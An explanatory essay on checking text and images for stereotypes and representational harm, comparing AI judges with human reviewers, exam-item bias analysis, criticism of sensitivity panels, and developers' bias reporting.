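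Splitting a review into separate questions can also make an AI model's judgments worse. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o scored how well responses followed instructions, its scores had a correlation of 0.54 with people's scores under one overall rubric and 0.17 under separate criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that small questions can make it harder to notice what a text as a whole leaves out. For example, every sentence of the clinic's leaflet might pass even if none told patients how to get an interpreter. A judge should therefore also answer one question about the complete text.

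There are still good reasons to ask the other questions separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives its judges one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects, in which one strong impression influences every answer. Separate answers also show where a judge is weak. In one *Autorubric* (2026) test, a judge caught 70% of the responses that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too wordy, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

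### Checking the judge against people

On precise technical questions, a judge can match people about as well as they match each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests software specifications, two human reviewers agreed on 89.6% of 852 decisions, and a single model judgement agreed with a human on 89.9%. Questions about stereotypes are less precise, and researchers have usually checked their judges on small samples:

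| Study | What the judge looked for | Texts checked | Who supplied the human labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Stereotypes in sentences, profiles and short essays | 150 | Two of the authors | Kappa of 0.79 |
| Panda and colleagues | Speculation, stereotypes, pity and refusals in descriptions | 120, all about vision impairment | Two annotators | Kappa of 0.72 to 0.83 |
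| Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* | Hate speech in AI-generated text | 7,838 | Annotators of an earlier dataset | 86.4% of labels |

In Kumar and colleagues' study, two authors agreed with each other slightly more closely, with a kappa of 0.87. When the researchers ran 200 responses through the judge again, 6% of its stereotype labels changed, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

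A more serious problem is that their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the seven models tested. It had the lowest stereotype score on all three tasks it judged, but on none of the four tasks scored with fixed rules. GPT-5.4-mini may stereotype less when it writes freely, but leniency towards its own writing would produce the same pattern. The researchers report agreement by task, not by which model wrote the response, so their figures don't show whether the judge favoured its own responses. The finding that GPT-5.4-mini stereotyped less in completed sentences than in forced choices is therefore less certain. The same doubt applies to the Unstereotype Alliance's advice to have AI assess its own work. A model from another company would be a safer choice.

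Panda and colleagues' AI judge matched the human label for stereotypes on 96% of 120 descriptions, so it made about five mistakes. That is a lot, because the accuracy and kappa together imply that only about 15 of the descriptions contained a stereotype. The check also covered only one of the nine kinds of disability in the audit.

Becker and colleagues compared far more labels. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, labeled 748 harmless texts as hateful and missed 270 hateful ones. On 900 newer texts, it again produced more false alarms (58) than misses (19). A judge that errs in this direction is suitable for a first pass, because a person who reviews only the flagged texts can correct false alarms but not misses.

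False alarms take up much more of people's time when real faults are rare. Nearly half the texts in the larger comparison were hateful. The judge caught 92% of those and wrongly flagged about 18% of the rest. If it performed equally well on 10,000 captions, 200 of them hateful, it would catch 184 hateful captions and flag about 1,760 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. Reviewers would still be needed, but they would read about 1,950 captions instead of 10,000. Ordinary captions would probably cause fewer false alarms than these texts did, because researchers had deliberately provoked many of the texts.

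The average also hides differences between groups. Becker and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts it found with the share of its flags that were right. The score was 0.96 for texts about Christians but 0.75 for texts about Asian people, 0.76 for Black people and 0.77 for non-binary people. A publisher that relied on the overall score would not know that its screening worked worst for those three groups.

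### Whose judgement the model reproduces

Kumar and colleagues' AI judge assessed portrayals of Dalits, Muslims and people with chronic illnesses, among others. Two authors wrote the definitions and the judge's instructions, then labeled the test sample. Their agreement with the judge shows that it applied their definitions, but two people can't speak for all these groups, whose members might not accept those definitions.

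In their abstract, Panda and colleagues describe their annotators as having lived experience of disability. In the appendix, they describe one annotator who had worked with accessibility technologies and another who was a "normally sighted" language-technology practitioner. The first may well be disabled, but that isn't stated in the appendix. Those two agreed closely with each other, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.88, while the disabled raters in the DisaBench study averaged only 0.31 on a broader set of questions.

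Pooling more people's answers into one label also hides disagreement among them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorts test items by how much the human raters agreed. For every criterion, more than a third of the items lacked strong consensus. A judge that matches the pooled label on such an item agrees with some of the raters and not others, and the overall score doesn't show which ones.

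*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) examined which people AI models agree with when they judge text. It compared the ratings of 23 freely downloadable models with 43,402 ratings by 971 people, whose gender, age, race and education were known. Each rating scored how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale.

An average would have hidden some of the disagreement. Four men and four women rated one Reddit comment, and both groups had the same average. But the men all chose the second or third point, while two of the women chose "not offensive at all" and one chose "very offensive". The researchers therefore compared whole distributions with

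s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1),

where K is the number of points on the scale and EMD, the "earth mover's distance", is the share of ratings that would have to move to make the distributions match, multiplied by how many points each has to move. A perfect match scores 1. For the men and women above, the distance is 1 and the score is 0.75.

When not told whose view to take, most models gave ratings closest to those of white people and those of people with a college degree. Among models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, the average gap between how well they matched white raters and how well they matched Black raters was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point. The models matched men's and women's ratings about equally well.

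Telling instruction-following models to answer as a member of the group made them match Black raters less well, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. On offensiveness, they also matched Asian raters and women less well. The match with white raters and with men improved slightly across the three tasks. Larger models were no better at taking on a group's view.

The models' ratings seem to reflect an assumption that certain people take offence easily. Women's ratings of offensiveness were almost identical to the overall average, but instructing the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Black raters did find the comments more offensive than average, by 0.052, but the equivalent instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. An employer who asked a judge to read the handbook "as a 61-year-old" might similarly get an exaggerated picture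 of how offended an older person would be, though the study found no clear effect for age in these models.

The study used tweets, Reddit comments and emails in English rather than AI-generated portrayals, and only a few people from each group rated each text. It also didn't include the strongest commercial models. Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier work on two commercial models, which also found that the models' ratings were furthest from those of Black raters. They advise against using such prompts instead of recruiting people from the groups concerned, and none of the other studies contradicts this advice.

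### Dividing the work

The evidence supports using a judge to screen a large batch and leaving the decisions to people. Of the twelve questions in the working checklist, a judge can make a first attempt at who appears, who is in a stereotyped role and who acts or decides, because the answers are mostly in the output. It can't determine whether the clinic provides interpreters or, unless the prompt includes this, what the organisation wants the piece to do. A person should also answer the fact-checking question.

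One way to find the doubtful cases is to look for inconsistent answers. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) ran each judgement ten times and used a checklist only where the judge's answers varied. This gave a significant improvement in 20 of 48 tests that compared two responses, and in none that scored a single response. An organisation could similarly have people read any output on which the judge's answers vary, along with every "ambiguous" answer and every quotation that doesn't occur in the text.

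A judge can also be wrong in the same way every time, so reviewers need to read a random sample of what it passed. In the example of 10,000 captions, about 8,000 would pass, including 16 hateful ones. A random sample of 300 would more likely than not miss all 16. Finding no faults in 300 captions means only that the true rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 80 faults in the 8,000.

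Before relying on a judge, the organisation should have people from the groups portrayed label some of its material without seeing the judge's answers. It should then compare their labels with the judge's for each group. In the StereoTales study, models tended to underrate harm in stereotypes about age, so a publisher of material for pensioners would need many labels from older people.

Using an AI model to review the two sentences in the staff handbook isn't worthwhile, because the employer would spend longer writing and testing the model's instructions than two colleagues would spend reading the page.

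## Do such checklists find real harm and change what is published?

Two colleagues who agree on the handbook page can't tell whether they missed anything, because they have only their own opinions to go by. Publishers of school and college tests, who have reviewed exam questions for bias for decades, can compare reviewers' opinions with test takers' answers. ETS (2022), the American testing organisation behind the GRE, dates its reviews to the 1960s and has required them since 1980. Its written guidelines now apply to anything that goes to 50 or more people outside the organisation, including posters and news releases.

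### How an exam question can be unfair

*Item Bias Review* (Hambleton and Rodgers, 1995) gives sample questions for people who review test items (exam questions). Reviewers use some of them to judge whether an item looks fair, checking that it shows a group's members in a wide range of roles, uses first names and titles in the same way for everyone, and avoids giving a whole group the same aptitudes or interests. An editor could apply nearly all of these fairness questions to other kinds of text, such as a staff handbook.

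Other questions are about bias. Hambleton and Rodgers call an item biased if something about it makes people of equal ability but from different groups score differently. In one of their examples, children had to find the object whose name began with the same sound as "hand". The right answer was "heart", but Black children, who understood the sounds, more often chose the car because "hog" was slang for a car. The item contained nothing rude or stereotyped, so a reviewer who didn't know the slang would have had no reason to flag it. Conversely, an item that called a woman a "housewife" would look bad to many reviewers even if women and men did equally well on it.

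Hambleton and Rodgers mention that some researchers think reviewers can judge whether an item looks fair but can't detect bias in this stricter sense. They suggest including questions about both on the form.

Test makers use scores to look for bias, and *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains how ETS does it. ETS matches people from different groups by their scores on the whole test, then compares how the matched people did on one item. Simply comparing the groups' success rates would be misleading, because one group may have had worse teaching. If a substantial gap remains after matching, the item shows "differential item functioning", or DIF.

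Suppose an item asks pupils to compare the weights of several objects, including a football. Among pupils with the same total score, 70% of boys and 60% of girls get it right. The boys' odds of success are 0.7/0.3 and the girls' are 0.6/0.4, so the ratio of the odds, α, is about 1.56. ETS combines such ratios across all score levels and converts the result to a scale on which negative numbers mean that the item is harder for girls:

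D = −2.35 ln α.

If the ratio were the same at every level, D would be about −1.0. If 55% of girls succeeded instead of 60%, D would be about −1.5, which is large enough for ETS's worst category if the sample is big enough to rule out chance. Test assemblers may use an item from that category only if the test can't do without it, they write down why, and a second person agrees. If the gap shows up only after people have taken the test, reviewers who had no part in writing the test, some of them from outside ETS, decide whether the item counts.

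Even a large gap doesn't prove an item unfair. In Zieky's example, women taking a nursing licensing test find a question about breast cancer easier than equally able men do. If every nurse ought to know the answer, the question should stay.

Popham (2012), in *Assessment Bias*, describes an example of the same mistake. Popham's team was building tests for a southern US state and flagged every item on which Black and white pupils' success rates differed by 10 points. The team compared raw success rates without matching pupils by ability, so the gaps were weaker evidence of bias than differential item functioning (DIF) would have been. Popham was willing to drop all the items on which Black children had done worse, but a committee of about 30 teachers, at least half of them African American, kept the vast majority. The African American teachers argued that the results showed poor teaching,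 and that without those items nobody could tell whether the teaching had improved. Deleting the items would have made the test look fairer while hiding the children's disadvantage.

### Do reviewers find the right items?

*Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees* (Engelhard, 1999) reports the most favourable result. After training, 39 members of a working review committee checked 75 items for eight kinds of cultural fault, such as unfairly favouring one sex, and eight kinds of technical fault, such as factual error. Their accuracy ranged from 83% to 94%. They did better on cultural faults than on technical ones, which is consistent with the medical panel mostly missing a false claim about skin thickness.

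However, accuracy here meant agreement with the researchers' earlier classification of the items. The study is good evidence that trained people can learn to apply a list as its designers intended, but it can't show that the listed faults affected anyone's score. Accuracy also makes reviewers look better than they are when faults are rare, as raw agreement does.

Test makers' experience suggests that review and score analysis often identify different items. ACT's *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* reports that reviewers check all items for bias and sensitivity before pupils try them out, yet some still show DIF in the trials. A diverse panel of experts then looks for the cause. Some of those items may be fair, like the nursing question, and so not mistakes by the reviewers. But a publisher who relied on the first review alone would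 not have re-examined any of them.

Subtle faults are harder for reviewers to agree on. *An Examination of Common Sensitivity Review Practices in Test Development* (Golubovich, Grand and colleagues, 2014) found that expert reviewers agreed only modestly about which items were insensitive. The reviewers mostly encountered subtle cases, and some lacked training or adequate guidance. Engelhard's high figures may therefore be about the best that review can achieve with training and clear categories, and an ordinary office review is likely to do worse.

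A reviewer who flags more faults isn't necessarily a better judge. Grand, Golubovich and colleagues (2013), in *The detection and influence of problematic item content in ability tests*, used signal detection analysis, which separates the ability to tell bad items from good ones from mere readiness to object. A common measure of that ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, F is the share of harmless items flagged by mistake, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Suppose one reviewer flags 80% of faulty items and 20% of harmless ones, while another flags 50% and 5%. Their scores are about 1.7 and 1.6, so they are almost equally good at telling the items apart. The first simply objects more readily.

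Grand and colleagues had students review test items and found that the students differed slightly in accuracy and in how readily they flagged items. The students' demographics predicted the quality of their reviews less well than other individual differences did. This is a reason to try reviewers out before appointing them, in addition to recruiting from different groups. A review still needs someone with the knowledge to recognise, for example, the wrong alphabet.

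In their other experiment, Grand and colleagues tested whether insensitive test items do harm. The items didn't produce differential item functioning (DIF) between men and women, and they didn't provoke negative reactions from test takers. Grand and colleagues had expected both effects, and many people in the field assume that such items do harm. Popham calls it common sense that an offended pupil will do worse on the offensive item and on those after it, and Hambleton and Rodgers think such a pupil may become "turned off".

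That result weakens the argument for review based on its effect on scores. But it comes from one study that compared scores by sex, and people of a particular religion or with a disability might respond differently. In an experiment by Wang, Bai and colleagues, women did rate stereotyped photo-search mistakes as more harmful than neutral ones. But the researchers asked directly about harm, whereas a person taking an ability test has other things to think about.

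### Demeaning content that does no measurable damage

The usual reply is that an insulting exam question would be wrong even if everyone who read it got full marks. ETS treats respect for test takers as a separate requirement from removing barriers that distort scores. Popham's definition of bias covers items that offend pupils as well as items that unfairly penalise them. Blodgett and colleagues took the same position on AI.

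I think most readers would accept this for a plainly contemptuous remark.

 

The drawback of this argument is that no experiment can show that a reviewer was wrong to call a sentence disrespectful, though one can test whether the sentence lowers scores. A reviewer who objects to the handbook's remark about older workers as disrespectful should therefore give that reason, and not claim that the remark will keep someone from being promoted.

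### Ravitch's criticism

Review can also go too far when nobody tests the reviewer's judgement. *Excised by the Language Police!* (2003), by the historian Diane Ravitch, describes passages that a panel rejected from a reading test for nine- and ten-year-olds. Ravitch sat on the board developing the test, which President Clinton had proposed but Congress never agreed to support.

The panel rejected an accurate passage about women making quilts on the American frontier because it showed women as "soft" and "submissive". It rejected an account of ancient Egypt for mentioning that rich people had grander houses. It also rejected a children's story by an African American author because one character, a Black girl, was weak at maths. In the story, she teaches another Black girl skipping and learns maths from her, each teaching what she does best. The panel was probably wrong about all three by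 the tests for telling a stereotype from an accurate statement, because the first two described real conditions and the third showed two members of a group who differ.

Two other cases are less clear. The panel voted 12 to 11 against a true story about a blind man who climbed Mount McKinley, partly because the majority thought it suggested that blind people were worse off than others in the face of danger. Ravitch finds this perverse, since an icy trail is harder to cope with when you can't see it. But many disabled people dislike stories that treat them as inspiring for being disabled, and Corvi and colleagues count some such praise as demeaning. Whether this story was demeaning in this way depends on its wording, which Ravitch could only paraphrase because the passages might still appear in a test. Because the vote was so close, the panel had good reason to ask some blind readers.

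The panel dropped a passage about owls after a Native American member explained that owls are taboo for the Navajo. The test publisher then noted that owls shouldn't appear in any future text or picture. Choosing another bird for a test that Navajo children will take is reasonable, because it's easy to do and a child can't skip the passage. But one person's remark wasn't enough to justify removing owls from all future texts and pictures.

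Ravitch's other evidence, about schoolbooks, shows that checklists can change what people publish. AFT's *Thin Gruel*, an extract from Ravitch's book in the magazine of an American teachers' union, draws on 2,261 pages of internal correspondence from the publisher Holt, Rinehart and Winston, which a lawsuit made public. Holt's 1973 reading books taught six-year-olds that dolls were for girls and trains were for boys. Women had written, edited and designed some of this material, and nobody had noticed a problem. After feminist groups complained, Holt issued guidelines in 1975 and revised the books. The editors reviewed every chapter against a detailed checklist, and for one volume they reported 146 female and 146 male characters.

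The correspondence also shows that the editors gave up some literary quality and realism. The editor of the series wrote of one story that he liked its ethnic aspect and its female lead but not the story itself. Colleagues agreed that another was "not great literature" but gained them "two points", for a girl in the lead and characters with Spanish-American names. They added a grandmother to a story to raise the number of old people, but agreed not to show old people with glasses, canes or wheelchairs. That rule was meant to prevent a stereotype, but it also erased the many old people who use those things.

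The numbers did not satisfy the critics either. Feminists in Texas counted the animals as well and found twice as many males as females. A committee in Seattle objected that the Black characters were mostly in sport and music.

Ravitch blames the guidelines for much of the blandness in American schoolbooks, but the Holt case can't show how much of it they caused. Conservative parents were demanding cuts at the same time, some over stories in which children lied or families quarrelled, and Holt was also simplifying the vocabulary. The series went out of print after Christian parents in Tennessee sued their school district over it, although the district won. Nobody had independent readers compare the old and new stories without knowing which were which. Still, the editors' comments are strong evidence that they chose some worse stories to meet a count.

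Testing organisations have acted on some of this criticism. New York State changed its policy in 2002 after a parent found that its exams had altered literary passages, and even a speech by the UN secretary-general Kofi Annan, to fit sensitivity guidelines. Education Week (2003) reports that critics later found further examples. Ravitch's remedies included telling the public how the reviews work. ETS now warns its reviewers against being too strict as well as too lax, and gives the example of someone who rejects a picture of a mother and child because it might upset orphans. It also points out that people read to learn new things, so a passage may cover an unfamiliar subject if it contains the information needed to answer the questions. That would rule out the panel's other complaint about the mountaineer, that children from flat regions would be at a disadvantage.

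An editor working with AI can avoid Holt's trade-off more easily, because asking for another draft takes very little effort. The clinic didn't have to accept a worse poster to get four men among its nine nurses. But a team that reviews only for portrayal can still approve dull or useless material, so somebody should also check that the revised version works at least as well as the original.

### Microsoft's checklist

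Research on AI checklists is much newer, and it has focused more on why people do or don't use them than on what they catch. Madaio's *AI Fairness Checklist* (Microsoft, 2020) accompanied a paper on "co-designing" checklists, which means developing them with the people who would use them. The checklist predates the current generation of chatbots and was written for teams that build any kind of AI system.

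The list covers six stages, from the first idea to the period after launch. It suggests raising the items at existing meetings, such as code reviews and meetings to decide whether to go ahead, which is a sensible way to keep the work from being put off. At the first stage, the team considers whether the system should exist at all and who would gain or lose power from it. If the team can't reduce a harm, it documents why and considers abandoning the project. Later, it tests the system with a range of users even if the system meets every fairness target, because the targets may not cover every harm. After launch, it revises the system regularly as social norms change.

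A common worry about any such checklist is that people will tick the boxes without thinking about the items. According to Madaio's preamble, completing the items won't guarantee fairness, and their purpose is to prompt discussion. Teams should add, change and remove items to suit their own systems, and can complete most items in several ways and to varying degrees. This flexibility should discourage mechanical answers, but it also makes a completed form hard to interpret. Two teams could tick the same item even if one spent a month consulting disabled users and the other spent ten minutes imagining what those users might say. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to see what each team changed as a result.

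### Why measurement tools go unused

A tool can find harm only if people use it. In the summer of 2024, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate systems built on language models for large companies, AI start-ups and a nonprofit (*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, 2025). All 12 knew of public tests and datasets for representational harm, but no more than two had used any given one.

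Participants mainly complained that the tools didn't measure what they were supposed to. One participant examined a dataset on gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many examples merely contained words about gender. Others found mislabelled examples, which made them doubt the rest. Half were uneasy about public benchmarks because a model might have seen the answers in training.

Everyone had also rejected some tool because it didn't fit the system they were evaluating. For example, a test built for casual chat was little use for workplace software. Many had written their own tests instead. Results could also be hard to use. As one person put it, "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem. Some gave low priority to harms they had no clear way to fix.

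Other obstacles were unrelated to the quality of the tools. Some participants couldn't send customers' data to an outside service or lacked a licence for the dataset. Some had no time to look for available tools, or felt that their employers gave them little reason to measure this kind of harm. One company preferred a short set of cases that a system had to pass before release, and its employee didn't know how to reduce a large benchmark to "the 30 cases that should not fail".

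These interviews can't show how common the problems are. Harvey and colleagues got one interview from unsolicited emails to 73 people, and they think people who had struggled with the tools were more likely to take part. Still, the complaints are specific enough to be useful. A written checklist avoids several of the obstacles, since it needs no licence, sends no data anywhere and can list the groups that matter for a particular leaflet. The complaint about vague concepts still applies, because a reviewer needs a definition of "stereotype" just as a benchmark does.

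The participants also rarely considered reliability, meaning whether a tool gives similar results when used again in the same way. Harvey and colleagues suggest that participants rejected most tools before they reached that question. This would be a serious omission for checklists, because reviewers often disagree.

An employer that regularly generates handbook pages could usefully borrow the idea of 30 cases. It could keep 30 prompts that have caused trouble before, run each one several times after every model update, and have someone review the results. This would test the employer's own material, and a failure would show which page needs fixing.

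### What developers publish about their own models

Developers could save their customers some of this work by publishing thorough results when they release a model. Reuel and colleagues scored how much developers report on bias and representational harm. A release scored 0 if it reported nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them. In a sample of 16 developers, Google averaged 2.0, Cohere 1.83, Meta 1.5, OpenAI 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22. Mistral averaged 0.27, and AI21 Labs, Stability AI and TII reported nothing.

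The quarterly averages for all developers show how uneven the reporting has been:

| Quarter | Models released | Average score for bias reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 (Q1) | 18 | 0.94 |
| Q2 2024 | 15 | 0.87 |
| Q3 2024 | 22 | 0.23 |
| Q4 2024 | 19 | 0.42 |
| Q1 2025 | 14 | 0.57 |
| Q2 2025 | 22 | 0.32 |
| Q3 2025 | 11 | 1.09 |

The jump at the end may only reflect which companies released models that summer. Reuel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each company with its own past, and found a decline at Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta, for instance, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for the latest release in the survey.

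In ten interviews in September 2025, people who work for AI developers gave some of the reasons. One said bias wasn't a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulation. Another thought companies worried more about toxic content because it was a more obvious threat to their reputation.

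The scores measure how much developers disclose, not how well their models behave. A company may test carefully without publishing the results, or publish a detailed report on a poor test. Still, customers can't use unpublished results to choose a model. The decline also suggests that a checklist may not keep working without support, since several of these companies reported less on bias over time even though they already knew how to do it.

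### A study that would settle the question

None of this research compares people who review with a checklist against similar people who review without one. Engelhard's 39 reviewers all worked from the same categories, Grand and colleagues compared reviewers with each other, and Harvey and colleagues asked about tools without testing them. If a checklist does improve reviewing, the improvement might come from its questions or from making people slow down and look. Results for AI models cannot replace such a comparison, although it is discouraging that telling the models in StereoTales to avoid stereotypes made only a modest difference.

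A useful experiment would randomly assign reviewers to three groups, all with the same amount of time per item. The first group would decide whether each text or picture was fit to publish, as editors normally do. The second would do the same task but also be asked, in general terms, to look for unfair treatment of social groups. The third would use the twelve-question checklist. Without the second group, the experiment couldn't show whether the checklist worked better than a one-line reminder.

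Half of the material should contain known faults. Some could be factual errors, such as a wrong alphabet or a false medical claim, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. For stereotypes and erasure, people from the groups portrayed would judge the material beforehand, and the researchers would record any disagreements among them. The other half should be harmless, because reviewers who object to everything would score well if all the material were faulty. It should include some passages that reviewers might wrongly flag, such as the clinic's true sentence about diabetes or the passage about quilts.

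Suppose the checklist raised the share of faults found from 50% to 65%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 10% to 25%. Reviewers would flag more items, but d′ would fall from about 1.3 to 1.1, meaning they had become slightly worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. An organisation might still accept the extra false alarms for medical leaflets, where a missed fault could be dangerous, but probably not for party invitations.

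The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the faults found, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

judgements of faulty items, if every judgement were independent. They wouldn't be, because some people are sharper than others. If each reviewer judged ten faulty items and the correlation between one person's answers were 0.1, the number would nearly double to about 730, or 73 reviewers in each group. The items should also vary widely, since a list that works on 20 pictures of nurses may not work on a leaflet.

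The reviewers should also revise what they reject, to show how checklists change the work as well as whether they find faults. Other people, including members of the groups portrayed, would then compare the original and revised versions without knowing which was which or who had used a checklist. They would judge accuracy and portrayal and, to test Ravitch's complaint directly, whether each version was clear, interesting and suited to its purpose.

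A publisher with a steady flow of material could run a version of this itself. For six months, it could randomly assign pages to the checklist or the usual review, then have outsiders examine a sample of the published pages from each group. It should also count the pages that editors withdrew, because withdrawing a page to avoid offending people also deprives readers of any help it would have given them.
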